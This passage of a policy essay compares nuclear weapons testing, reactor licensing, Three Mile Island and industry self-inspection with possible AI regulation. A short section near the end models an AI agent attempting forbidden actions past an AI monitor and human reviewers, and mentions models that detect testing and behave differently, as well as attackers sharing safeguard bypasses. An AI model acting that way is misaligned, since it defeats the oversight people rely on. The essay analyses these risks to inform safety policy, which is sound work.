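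That history is good evidence that protest made a difference. Underground tests cost more, so weapons designers would have had much less reason to switch to them if nobody had objected to fallout. But the protesters wanted all testing to stop, and they got only the part of their demand that governments could verify from a distance and meet while still developing new weapons.

### Testing and the movement after 1963

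Strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half within four years. France and China refused to sign the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. No country has tested in the atmosphere since.

Underground testing became routine. Some explosions leaked, and the two superpowers tacitly agreed not to publicise each other's leaks, according to documents released by the National Security Archive (2013). The worst American leak, from a test called Baneberry in December 1970, produced a cloud 8,000 feet high and spread radioactive particles into Canada. It made the front pages, and the United States suspended testing for six months to improve containment.

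Meanwhile, the protest movement shrank. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes this to exhaustion, the Vietnam War, and a belief that the treaty and better relations with Moscow had ended the danger. A treaty banning all nuclear tests came only in 1996, and the United States signed but never ratified it.

Supporters had also hoped that the 1963 treaty would stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, thinks it slowed their spread by making tests much more expensive. But in April 1964, American intelligence analysts concluded that the cost of testing underground would not deter a new nuclear power.

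### What this suggests for AI

The survey could be a model for studying harm from ordinary use of AI. Families could donate records of their children's conversations with chatbots, and independent researchers could measure how often the chatbots gave dangerous advice. Like the teeth, the records would show what the children had been exposed to, but not whether it had harmed them. They would still give the public evidence that did not come from the developers.

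Winning a rule is a separate problem, because software is harder to monitor than the test explosions that Vermeer mentions. Outsiders can easily see when a company releases an AI model to the public, but they would struggle to tell what it is training or using internally. Public pressure might therefore lead to a ban on releasing dangerous models that still lets developers build and use them in-house.

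Such a ban would prevent much of the harm from ordinary use and misuse, provided nobody stole the model, just as moving tests underground greatly reduced fallout. It would do much less to prevent loss of control, because that can happen inside the company that built the system.

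## Licensing nuclear reactors, and the charge that it went too far

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which denied that fallout harmed anyone, also decided whether civilian reactors were safe enough to build. Congress had created it in 1946 mainly to develop weapons. In 1954 Congress let private companies into nuclear power and also made the AEC responsible for helping the new industry grow and keeping it safe.

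These tasks conflicted, because an official who delayed a reactor over a safety question also delayed the agency's programme. The conflict became public in 1972, when the AEC held hearings on the emergency systems that cool a reactor after a pipe breaks. Some of its own experts testified that they doubted the evidence that those systems would work.

In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection the following January, while research and promotion went to a body that later became part of the Department of Energy (DOE). The split was meant to separate regulators from promoters in law, budget and organisation. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) argues that without this separation, industries gain control over their regulators.

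### What an applicant has to show

Nobody may build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without the NRC's approval. Under the original procedure, a company needs a construction permit and then an operating licence. Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* reports that 98 per cent of the country's operating plants got their licences this way.

The company submits a safety analysis report, which describes the design and the site, works through hypothetical accidents, and explains what would prevent or limit each one. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, written in 2020, the agency's staff then check:

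- the site, including its earthquakes, weather, water and surrounding population
- the design, and how the plant would respond to accidents
- whether the company has the technical skill to run it
- the radioactive material it would release in normal operation
- the emergency plans.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, also reviews the application. Before the NRC issues a construction permit, a board of one lawyer and two technical specialists holds a public hearing. Opponents can ask to join the hearing as full parties.

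The NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof* places that burden on the applicant. The applicant must meet the NRC's standard of "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", but does not have to prove that an accident is impossible. Companies could keep selling asbestos while evidence was missing, but a reactor cannot run until the applicant has provided it.

That protects the public from untested designs, but it can also keep a safe reactor from running. The regulator's incentives make this more likely, since people will blame officials for an accident at a plant they approved but will seldom blame them for the effects of not building one. The NRC also relies mainly on information from the applicant, so a company that explains its design poorly can wait a long time for an answer.

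Neither opponents of nuclear plants nor the companies building them liked the two-step procedure. Tyson Smith, writing in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, explains that opponents thought the NRC would never refuse an operating licence to a plant that was already built. Companies complained that it was hard to change a design during construction, even to make it safer. In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction starts. The company must then pass inspections and tests specified in the licence before it loads fuel. The NRC can also certify a standard design for 15 years, so that each new applicant does not have to defend it again.

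### Calculating the chance of an accident

At first, regulators mainly asked whether a plant could withstand a fixed list of severe accidents. The list left out many combinations of smaller failures and did not show how likely any accident was. Probabilistic risk assessment is meant to address both problems. Analysts take an event that could start an accident and draw a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a safety system could fail to respond to it.

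Imagine a plant where a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Two pumps can supply emergency water, and one is enough, but both draw it through the same valve. Each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the valve sticks once in 10,000. Cooling fails if both pumps fail or the valve sticks:

chance that both pumps fail = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

chance that cooling fails ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002

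chance of core damage in a year = 0.001 × 0.0002 = 0.0000002, or 1 in 5 million

The tree shows engineers where an improvement would help. A third pump would only halve the risk, because the valve causes the other half.

The first line is correct only if the pumps fail independently. If one pump failure in ten instead has a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both pumps, the chance that both fail is about 0.0011. The yearly risk of core damage is then about 1 in 850,000, nearly six times higher, although each pump is as reliable as before.

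The AEC commissioned the first full assessment of this kind, and the NRC published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated the chances that a reactor core would melt, that radiation would escape the containment building, and that people would fall ill or die. They put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one meltdown among 100 reactors would be about 1 in 200 each year, or 14 per cent over 30 years. The team expected most meltdowns to kill few people or none.

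In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute (a research group critical of the AI industry), Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) point out that the study's team had poor data on how often equipment fails and overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing parts. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The panel could not tell whether they were too high or too low, but it thought the method was worth keeping. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, which had compared reactor accidents with meteorite strikes. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down. The study had rated this type of accident among the most probable, and the NRC went back to the method.

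So the study was more useful for finding weak points than for estimating the overall probability of an accident. An analyst who leaves out earthquakes can still discover that a reactor's safety depends on one valve, but will underestimate the overall probability by an unknown amount.

### The charge of overregulation

Critics of the NRC say it made reactors so slow and expensive to build that Americans burned coal and gas instead. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, makes part of this argument. It notes that the country authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978. Only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. The order also suggests that the NRC has an interest in long reviews because it charges applicants by the hour, according to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026).

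Joe Dominguez, who runs Constellation, the largest American operator of nuclear plants, called regulatory delay the industry's biggest problem. At the signing of Trump's nuclear orders, he complained that companies were "answering silly questions, not the important ones" (NBC Los Angeles, *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*).

The most serious part of the charge concerns deaths from air pollution. *Electricity generation and health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007) estimated from European data that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity and gas about 3, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes fewer than 0.1. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. By these estimates, replacing it with coal would cause about 190 deaths a year, and replacing it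 with gas about 22. A modern coal plant with good filters would cause fewer deaths, but still far more than the reactor in normal operation.

These deaths count against regulation only if the rules stopped a reactor and a fossil-fuel plant took its place. American demand for electricity grew by about 7 per cent a year until the oil crisis of 1973, then much more slowly, so utilities no longer needed many of the reactors they had ordered. More recently, cheap natural gas helped close a dozen reactors that already had their licences. Some unbuilt reactors would certainly have replaced coal, but counting 190 deaths a year for every cancelled order would greatly exaggerate the toll.

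### What made reactors expensive

Koomey and Hultman (2007), in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970–2005*, calculated that electricity from individual reactors cost between about 3 and 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, including construction, finance and operation. The same federal agencies regulated all these plants, so federal rules alone are unlikely to explain such a wide spread. But the rules, interest rates and plant sizes all changed over the period, and the range does not show how much each change affected costs.

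Comparing countries helps a little. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares "overnight" costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest to pay. American reactors begun in the late 1960s cost $600–900 per kilowatt of capacity, and those begun a few years later cost $1,800–2,500. Reactors still under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident cost $1,800–11,000. In South Korea, by contrast, costs fell by about half between the first reactors of the 1970s and those of the 2000s.

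Reactor costs in the United States began rising before the NRC existed, although the AEC was also adding rules then. South Korea shows that costs do not have to keep rising, but regulation is not the only difference between the two countries. One state-owned Korean utility built similar plants repeatedly, while dozens of American utilities ordered their own versions.

Koomey, Hultman and a colleague replied in 2017 that overnight costs leave out the cost of delay, and that nobody had independently checked the South Korean figures. The first objection matters for licensing because a rule that delays construction can be very expensive even if it adds no equipment. If a company spends $4 billion evenly over five years at 10 per cent interest, the finished plant costs about $5.1 billion, but if the same spending is spread over twelve years, it costs about $7.5 billion. Lovering and colleagues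 defended overnight costs as the better way to compare plants, because interest rates vary between countries and decades. The South Korean record also looks less impressive since investigators discovered in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts.

Eash-Gates, Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues (2020) separated the causes of rising costs most directly in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, which breaks American costs down by component and activity. Over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry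 had expected.

Defenders of the NRC can take this as evidence that poor management caused most of the rise in costs. But regulation may be responsible for some of the soft costs. If a rule changes while a plant is half built, engineers redraw the plans, supervisors oversee the corrections, and labourers stand idle. An accountant would record all of this as engineering, supervision and low productivity, so the study's breakdown of spending may not show why the company had to spend the money.

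The two reactors finished at Vogtle, in Georgia, in 2023 and 2024 suggest that licensing is often a smaller problem than construction. The NRC took about four years to license them, and construction took roughly another eleven. The project cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The builders began with an incomplete design, factories delivered faulty modules, and the reactor supplier went bankrupt. Deciding the application in 18 months would have saved about two and a half years out of fifteen.

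The studies support a narrower charge than critics usually make. Rules that changed during construction probably made many American reactors much more expensive. There is little evidence that a shorter review alone would make reactors cheap, or that the country could have kept the savings from building one standard design repeatedly while each utility ordered its own design.

### Executive Order 14300

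The order requires the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of existing ones within 12. It also requires the agency to rewrite all its regulations and to weigh economic and national-security benefits alongside safety. The goal is to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. One reason for the hurry is AI data centres' use of electricity.

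By May 2026 the NRC had 33 rule changes in progress, compared with the three to six it normally completes in a year. It had also issued TerraPower a permit to build a reactor in Wyoming, the first construction permit in decades for a commercial reactor of an advanced design. In March it completed new licensing rules that let designers choose how to show that an unconventional reactor is safe (Broadband Breakfast, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework*, 2026). Not all of these changes came from Trump. Congress had asked for the new licensing rules in 2019, and a rule that exempts many routine approvals from environmental assessment dates from a 2024 proposal.

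Later changes affect outside review of applications. Contested hearings announced on or after 3 December 2026 have strict deadlines, and the NRC expects most to finish within about 11 to 13.5 months. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the agency dropped a plan to limit representation by non-lawyers. Another rule would restrict the expert advisory committee to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and end its routine review of licence renewals. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

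In July 2026 the NRC also proposed to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The proposal, which is not yet final, would replace ALARA with specific precautions that become stricter as doses approach the legal limit. The order had also pressed the agency to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, but the NRC found no scientific basis for declaring any dose safe and kept the model (Mondaq, *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework*, 2026).

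DOE has gone further and has already stopped using ALARA, according to McDermott (2026), *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. Under a pilot programme, it can authorise private companies to build and run test reactors outside the national laboratories without an NRC licence. The NRC now lets those companies reuse the test results when they apply to build commercial plants. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that they must identify every difference between the test and commercial reactors that could affect safety. The pilot programme partly reverses the 1974 split, because a department that promotes nuclear power is again approving reactors.

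### Faster, but as safe?

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, says the agency is removing ambiguity, not lowering its standards. He compares ALARA to telling drivers to go as slowly as reasonably achievable on a road that already has a speed limit. Drivers would not know whether that meant 50 miles an hour or 25, and he argues that designers of new reactors have the same problem. Emily Caffrey, a radiation physicist quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), agrees that people differ over what is reasonable and that companies took ever stricter precautions as a result.

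Guerra and Khlaaf object that the order sets the same deadline for every type of reactor, including designs with no safety record. They also think it gives DOE and the military too much influence over safety rules, since both want power for AI quickly. In their view, critics misread ALARA, which always allowed for cost, and blame it for delays that had many causes. They argue that nuclear power has a good safety record because of the practices that the government is now weakening.

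Their objection to the deadline is persuasive for new designs. An applicant with an untested cooling system has more to prove than one that copies an existing plant, and the review should take longer. Formally, the NRC can still refuse a licence in month 18, so the burden of proof has not moved. Nieh told Reuters that the agency would take more time if needed (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). But officials under pressure to meet a deadline may find it easier to approve a doubtful application than to explain why they turned it down.

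The argument about the NRC's independence is more evenly balanced. The White House now reviews the NRC's rules before they become final, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded in September 2026 that the orders had compromised the agency's political independence. Nieh rejects this. The agency's decision to keep the linear model is some evidence for his view, since the order had called for the opposite.

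Losing experienced staff may do more harm than any single rule. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* data. An agency with fewer experts can meet its deadlines only by checking less or by relying more on what applicants tell it.

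Accident statistics will not settle the dispute soon. Suppose that ten new reactors each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melting per year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one meltdown is about 0.5 per cent. If weaker reviews made the reactors ten times as dangerous, that chance would still be only about 5 per cent. A decade without an accident would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the changes were safe, much as a few healthy years in a cleaner factory provided little evidence about the danger of asbestos.

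### Licences for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license AI development above a certain level of capability. He proposed a new agency that could withdraw a licence from a company that broke its safety standards. Two years later a senator asked him about a heavy-handed system in which the government approves AI in advance, and Altman said it would be disastrous. The two answers are compatible if he wanted licences for only a few very powerful models, but he had become more worried about the burden of asking permission.

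Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who later co-wrote the report on nuclear licensing, drew the comparison in TIME in October 2023, in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*. She argued that companies that liken the dangers of AI to those of nuclear weapons should accept the obligations of nuclear engineers. As in the later affirmative-safety proposal, developers would have to show before deployment that their systems stay within a tolerable level of risk, and a few tests that a company designs and reports itself would not be enough.

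Several of the studies Hatz reviews also treat the NRC as a possible blueprint. They recommend one outside body with its own technical experts to oversee AI systems during development and testing as well as after release. Under some of these proposals, private auditors could examine a company's management and security, but the government would handle the most important safety tests.

A nuclear-style licence could have two stages, with one permit to train a model and another to release it. The training permit matters most for loss of control, which could happen before the public uses the model, while the release permit matters more for misuse and harm from ordinary use. The old objection to two-step licensing would apply too, because a regulator would find it hard to refuse release after a company had spent billions of dollars on training.

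Many opponents of licensing think it would mainly protect the companies already in the lead. A $20 million review is trivial for a company that spends billions on training, but could ruin a start-up that has raised $50 million. Strict licensing might also amount to a ban on models that anyone can download, because their developers cannot promise to control how people use them.

The history of nuclear power partly supports this view. Nieh expects the end of ALARA to change little for large existing plants and to help companies that design new, smaller ones. Supporters of the rule on reusing test results included two reactor start-ups, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission. Established operators also complain about the NRC, but they already have their licences.

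The objection is strongest against a licence that every AI developer would need. A government could exempt smaller models and pay for reviews out of taxes instead of charging applicants by the hour. Newcomers that wanted to compete with the most advanced developers would still bear the burden, as they should if their systems are just as dangerous. Whether the licence protected the public would also depend on who issued it, because a department responsible for winning a race in AI would have the same conflict of interest as the AEC.

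### Can anyone calculate the probability of an AI accident?

A fault tree for an AI system is easy to draw. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, attempts something forbidden in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. A second AI system monitors it and misses 1 in 100 of these attempts, and a human reviewer misses 1 in 10 of those that get past the monitor. If the three failures are independent, a forbidden action succeeds in 1 of every 10 million tasks, or once every ten days at a company whose agents perform a million tasks a day.

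If the monitor is a copy of the agent and tends to overlook the same things, so that it misses half of the attempts, forbidden actions succeed five times a day. Two copies of a model, like two pumps with the same manufacturing defect, can fail together, so the calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of how often they do.

The individual numbers are also harder to obtain for AI models than for pumps. Testers can estimate some of them for harm from ordinary use. If a model gives no dangerous advice in 30,000 realistic test conversations, its true failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. But this holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. Researchers have found that some AI models, unlike pumps, can detect that they are being tested, and they may behave differently as a result.

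Misuse failures are not random, because attackers search for a request that gets past the safeguards and can reuse and share it once they find it. A safeguard that stops 99.9 per cent of randomly chosen attempts may therefore stop almost none of a skilled attacker's. The main difficulty with loss of control is that nobody can list all the ways it might happen, and the calculated risk omits any sequence that analysts miss. The 1975 study had the same flaw, although its authors understood reactors far better than anyone yet understands large AI models.

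So a licence should not depend on a developer's claim that the chance of disaster is below 1 in 100,000. In nuclear practice, calculations of such probabilities are one part of a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Verma and Williams found only a few attempts to extend safety cases to AI in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and the examples they cite were limited in scope and concerned hypothetical systems.

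A regulator could still require developers to draw the fault tree and ask what happens if the monitor fails, or if one fault disables several safeguards at once. The people who run the system would have to work out the answers themselves. Guerra and Khlaaf make this point about the AI tools that companies now sell for drafting nuclear licence documents. They argue that the paperwork is meant to make operators understand and control the risks of their own plant, and they cite NASA researchers who found no good evidence that language models can write sound safety arguments. An AI developer that had its model write the model's own safety case would have the documents without understanding the risks, and would be relying on the system whose safety was in question.

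## Three Mile Island and the industry's inspection of itself

Once a company is licensed to run a reactor, safety depends largely on the people in the control room. On 28 March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island, a plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, misunderstood a small fault and let part of a reactor core melt. By the end of that year, American nuclear companies had set up an organisation through which they inspect one another. Several people now want AI companies to copy it.

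### The stuck valve

The reactor, Unit 2, had been in commercial service for three months. Its core heated water in a sealed primary circuit, which passed the heat to a second circuit that made steam for the turbine. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* dates the first fault to about 4 a.m., when the pumps that fed the second circuit stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. But a reactor that has shut down still needs cooling, because radioactive decay continues to produce heat, at first about 6 per cent of the reactor's full power.

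Pressure rose in the primary circuit, and a relief valve opened to let steam out. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

The operators thought the relief valve was closed. A light on the control panel went out when the control system signaled the valve to close, whether or not the valve moved. No instrument measured the depth of water over the core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators judged the water level from a gauge on the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit, with the relief valve at its top. As water escaped, steam formed elsewhere in the circuit and pushed water up into this tank, so the gauge rose while the reactor was losing water.

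Emergency pumps had started by themselves and would have kept the core covered. But the operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill up, because without a cushion of steam at the top they could lose control of the pressure. Less than five minutes into the accident, they cut back the emergency flow. Later the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam mixed with water, and the operators turned them off. The water level fell below the top of the core and the fuel overheated.

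At about 6.20 a.m. a supervisor who had just arrived had the operators close a second valve in the same pipe, which stopped the leak. Engineers learned only years later, when they got cameras into the vessel, that about half the core had melted.

### A small release and a large alarm

Very little radiation reached the public. The NRC estimates that the 2 million people in the area received an average of about 0.01 millisieverts, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and that nobody at the edge of the site received more than 1 millisievert. Under the linear no-threshold model, that average implies roughly one eventual death from cancer, in a population where several hundred thousand people would die of cancer anyway.

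Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group, disputes these doses. It cites the epidemiologist Steven Wing, who re-analysed cancer records and found more lung cancer where the radioactive plumes had passed. Wing accepted that the official doses were too low to cause such an increase so quickly, and concluded that they were wrong. He pointed to reports of rashes, vomiting and hair loss after the accident.

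Symptoms like those would require radiation doses around a thousand times the highest official estimate. Government agencies collected thousands of samples of air, water, milk and soil and found only very low levels of radioactive material from the accident, which is hard to reconcile with such doses. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, an appeal court dismissed the claims of 2,000 people in 2003 because they had no evidence of a harmful dose.

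People living nearby in 1979 had none of these figures. Two days after the accident, the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. NRC officials feared, wrongly, that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. About 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown, had opened twelve days before the accident.

Public support for nuclear power fell from a record 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. The polls were two years apart, so the Three Mile Island accident may not explain the whole fall.

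### The warning from Ohio

Almost the same sequence had already occurred on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The feedwater stopped, the relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. But Davis-Besse was running at only 9 per cent of full power, so it had much less heat to remove. After about twenty minutes the operators realised that the valve was open and shut off the leak, and the reactor was undamaged.

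Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, saw how dangerous the operators' decision would have been at full power. In February 1978 he urged his colleagues to tell every customer not to cut back emergency cooling too early. They raised questions about the proposed instruction, memos about it went unanswered, and no warning reached Three Mile Island in the thirteen months before the accident. The NRC had also looked into the incident but did not warn other plants about the mistake.

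Nobody had the job of making sure that an incident at one plant changed what operators did at the others. Unlike the directors of Turner Brothers, the people at Babcock & Wilcox do not seem to have wanted to hide the problem.

### The Kemeny Commission

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of twelve, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate the accident. It reported in October 1979 that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But it put much of the blame on the people who had trained the operators, written confusing procedures, and designed a control room where more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Given these weaknesses, the commissioners thought an accident like this one had been "eventually inevitable".

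The commissioners also strongly criticized the NRC. They thought its staff had come to equate following the rules with being safe, and that the rules concentrated on large pipe breaks although small leaks were more likely. They wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five members, but this did not happen. They did not call for a halt to new plants, but said the industry should set and police its own standards of excellence.

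The NRC then demanded better training, clearer instruments and regular emergency drills. It also expanded its recent resident inspector programme, so that at least two inspectors now live near each plant and work only there.

### How the institute works

The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, though no law required it. Every organisation with a licence to build or run an American commercial reactor has belonged to it ever since. It now has 22 members. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

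INPO's main tool is peer review. A team of INPO staff and people who do the same jobs at other plants visits a site, watches how people work, and compares what it sees with INPO's standards, which often go beyond what the law requires. The team briefs the company's chief executive before it leaves. The company gets a written report and an overall numerical score, and INPO later checks whether the company has fixed the problems.

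INPO has about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. Roughly a third of its technical staff are on loan from member companies for 18 to 24 months, and it expected to borrow another 650 people for short visits in 2025. Both groups bring what they have seen elsewhere back to their employers.

INPO's reports are confidential. Members may not use them for commercial advantage and are supposed to keep them out of lawsuits. INPO argues that plant staff would not speak frankly otherwise. Campaigners tried to obtain some of the reports from the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold them. But if INPO discovers that a plant is breaking federal rules, it must make sure the NRC is told.

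The pressure to improve comes mainly from other chief executives, who make up most of INPO's board. At closed meetings, INPO's president has shown them each company's scores by name. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, called the chief executives' involvement the key to INPO's success. If a company does not respond, INPO can go to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership.

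Suspension is a serious threat because of insurance. The industry's mutual insurer receives the reports, and scores affect members' premiums. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. American law also makes reactor owners share the cost of a severe accident at any plant, so each has a financial reason to care how the others are run.

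### What the record shows

A year after the accident, American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time. By 2010 the figure had been above 90 per cent for three years, according to Claims Journal. INPO, using a slightly different measure, puts the median at the end of 2024 above 93 per cent.

Those figures measure output more than safety. A well-run plant breaks down less often, but managers can also raise output by keeping a reactor running when they ought to stop it. More direct measures of safety have improved too. Around 1980 a typical American reactor had several unplanned emergency shutdowns a year, and by the 2000s it had fewer than one. Radiation doses to workers are close to their lowest ever. Between 2007 and 2023 only two events at power reactors were serious enough for the NRC to report to Congress as "abnormal occurrences": a fire at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska and a broken cooling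 valve at Browns Ferry in Alabama.

Progress has become harder. Emergency shutdowns rose again in late 2023 and early 2024, and INPO admits that the industry is struggling to meet its goal of halving significant failures from the 2021 level.

No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The country's reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since then, and even at the meltdown rate estimated in the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, one would expect only about 0.2 meltdowns.

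Opinions differ on who deserves credit for the improvements. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first detailed history of INPO, describes it as a surprising success for self-regulation. Devanney thinks INPO's inspectors were experienced operators who knew what to look for, while the NRC's were inept. The NRC mainly credits its own reforms and lists the founding of INPO among the changes that followed the accident.

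The totals can't separate INPO's effect from that of the NRC's new rules, because both arrived within months of each other and applied to every plant. Financial incentives also mattered. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that output rose by about 10 per cent at plants whose owners began to sell power in competitive markets, mostly because those owners shortened shutdowns for refuelling and repair.

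The history of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, suggests that INPO and the NRC needed each other. For years INPO criticised the plant's management with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board that its senior managers were at fault, and the two most senior left in 1988. The NRC was not in a position to replace the managers itself, and the board acted on INPO's criticism only once the plant was losing money.

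### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor at Davis-Besse found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining, less than half an inch thick, held back the pressure. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out through a far bigger opening than the valve that stuck open in 1977.

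The acid had been leaking for years, and rust-coloured deposits had repeatedly clogged the plant's air filters. INPO's teams and the NRC's resident inspectors were regularly in the plant during that time, but neither group found the hole. In late 2001 the NRC was ready to order the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but it let the owner, FirstEnergy, keep running it until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a desire to save the company money had influenced the decision.

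Sharing information would not have been enough to prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse. The NRC had warned all operators about boric acid corrosion in 1988, and the plant's managers knew about the deposits but put off dealing with them. Peer reviewers may go easy on a plant if they expect its staff to review their own plant, though outsiders can't check whether that happened here because the reports are secret. INPO published principles for a "strong nuclear safety culture" in 2004, and its teams now assess whether managers put safety first.

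### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive material across Europe and damaged public confidence in reactors everywhere. In 1989 operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to carry out international peer reviews. INPO runs one of its four regional centres.

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was a member of WANO. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the emergency power supplies at its Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible there, but the company had not built defences against it. At that time, WANO's reviewers looked mainly at how people ran a plant rather than at whether its sea wall was high enough.

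When the Fukushima disaster happened in 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO, the plant's operator. Japan created a separate regulator that year, 38 years after the US Congress had voted to split the Atomic Energy Commission for much the same reason.

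### Are such accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote a paper for the Kemeny Commission, doubted that better management could prevent accidents like Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that technologies that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however well people run them. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see at the time. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department can usually wait.

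Three Mile Island fits this description well. Besides the stuck valve and the misleading light, there were valves on the backup feedwater pipes that someone had left closed, and a repair tag hid one of the lights that would have shown they were closed. None of these faults would have been serious alone. Perrow thought that extra safety devices might not help, since each is one more part that can fail or mislead. He recommended abandoning nuclear power.

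A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which all ran dangerous technology with very few accidents. These "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, had people check each other's work and rewarded staff for reporting their own mistakes, and on a carrier even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

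The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever exploded by accident, which seemed to support the Berkeley group. But Sagan uncovered a long series of near-accidents, some caused by safety measures, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because a plant that has had no accident may not have had one yet. It also doesn't explain every nuclear failure. At Davis-Besse in 2002 and at Fukushima, the people in charge had years to act and enough information to know they should.

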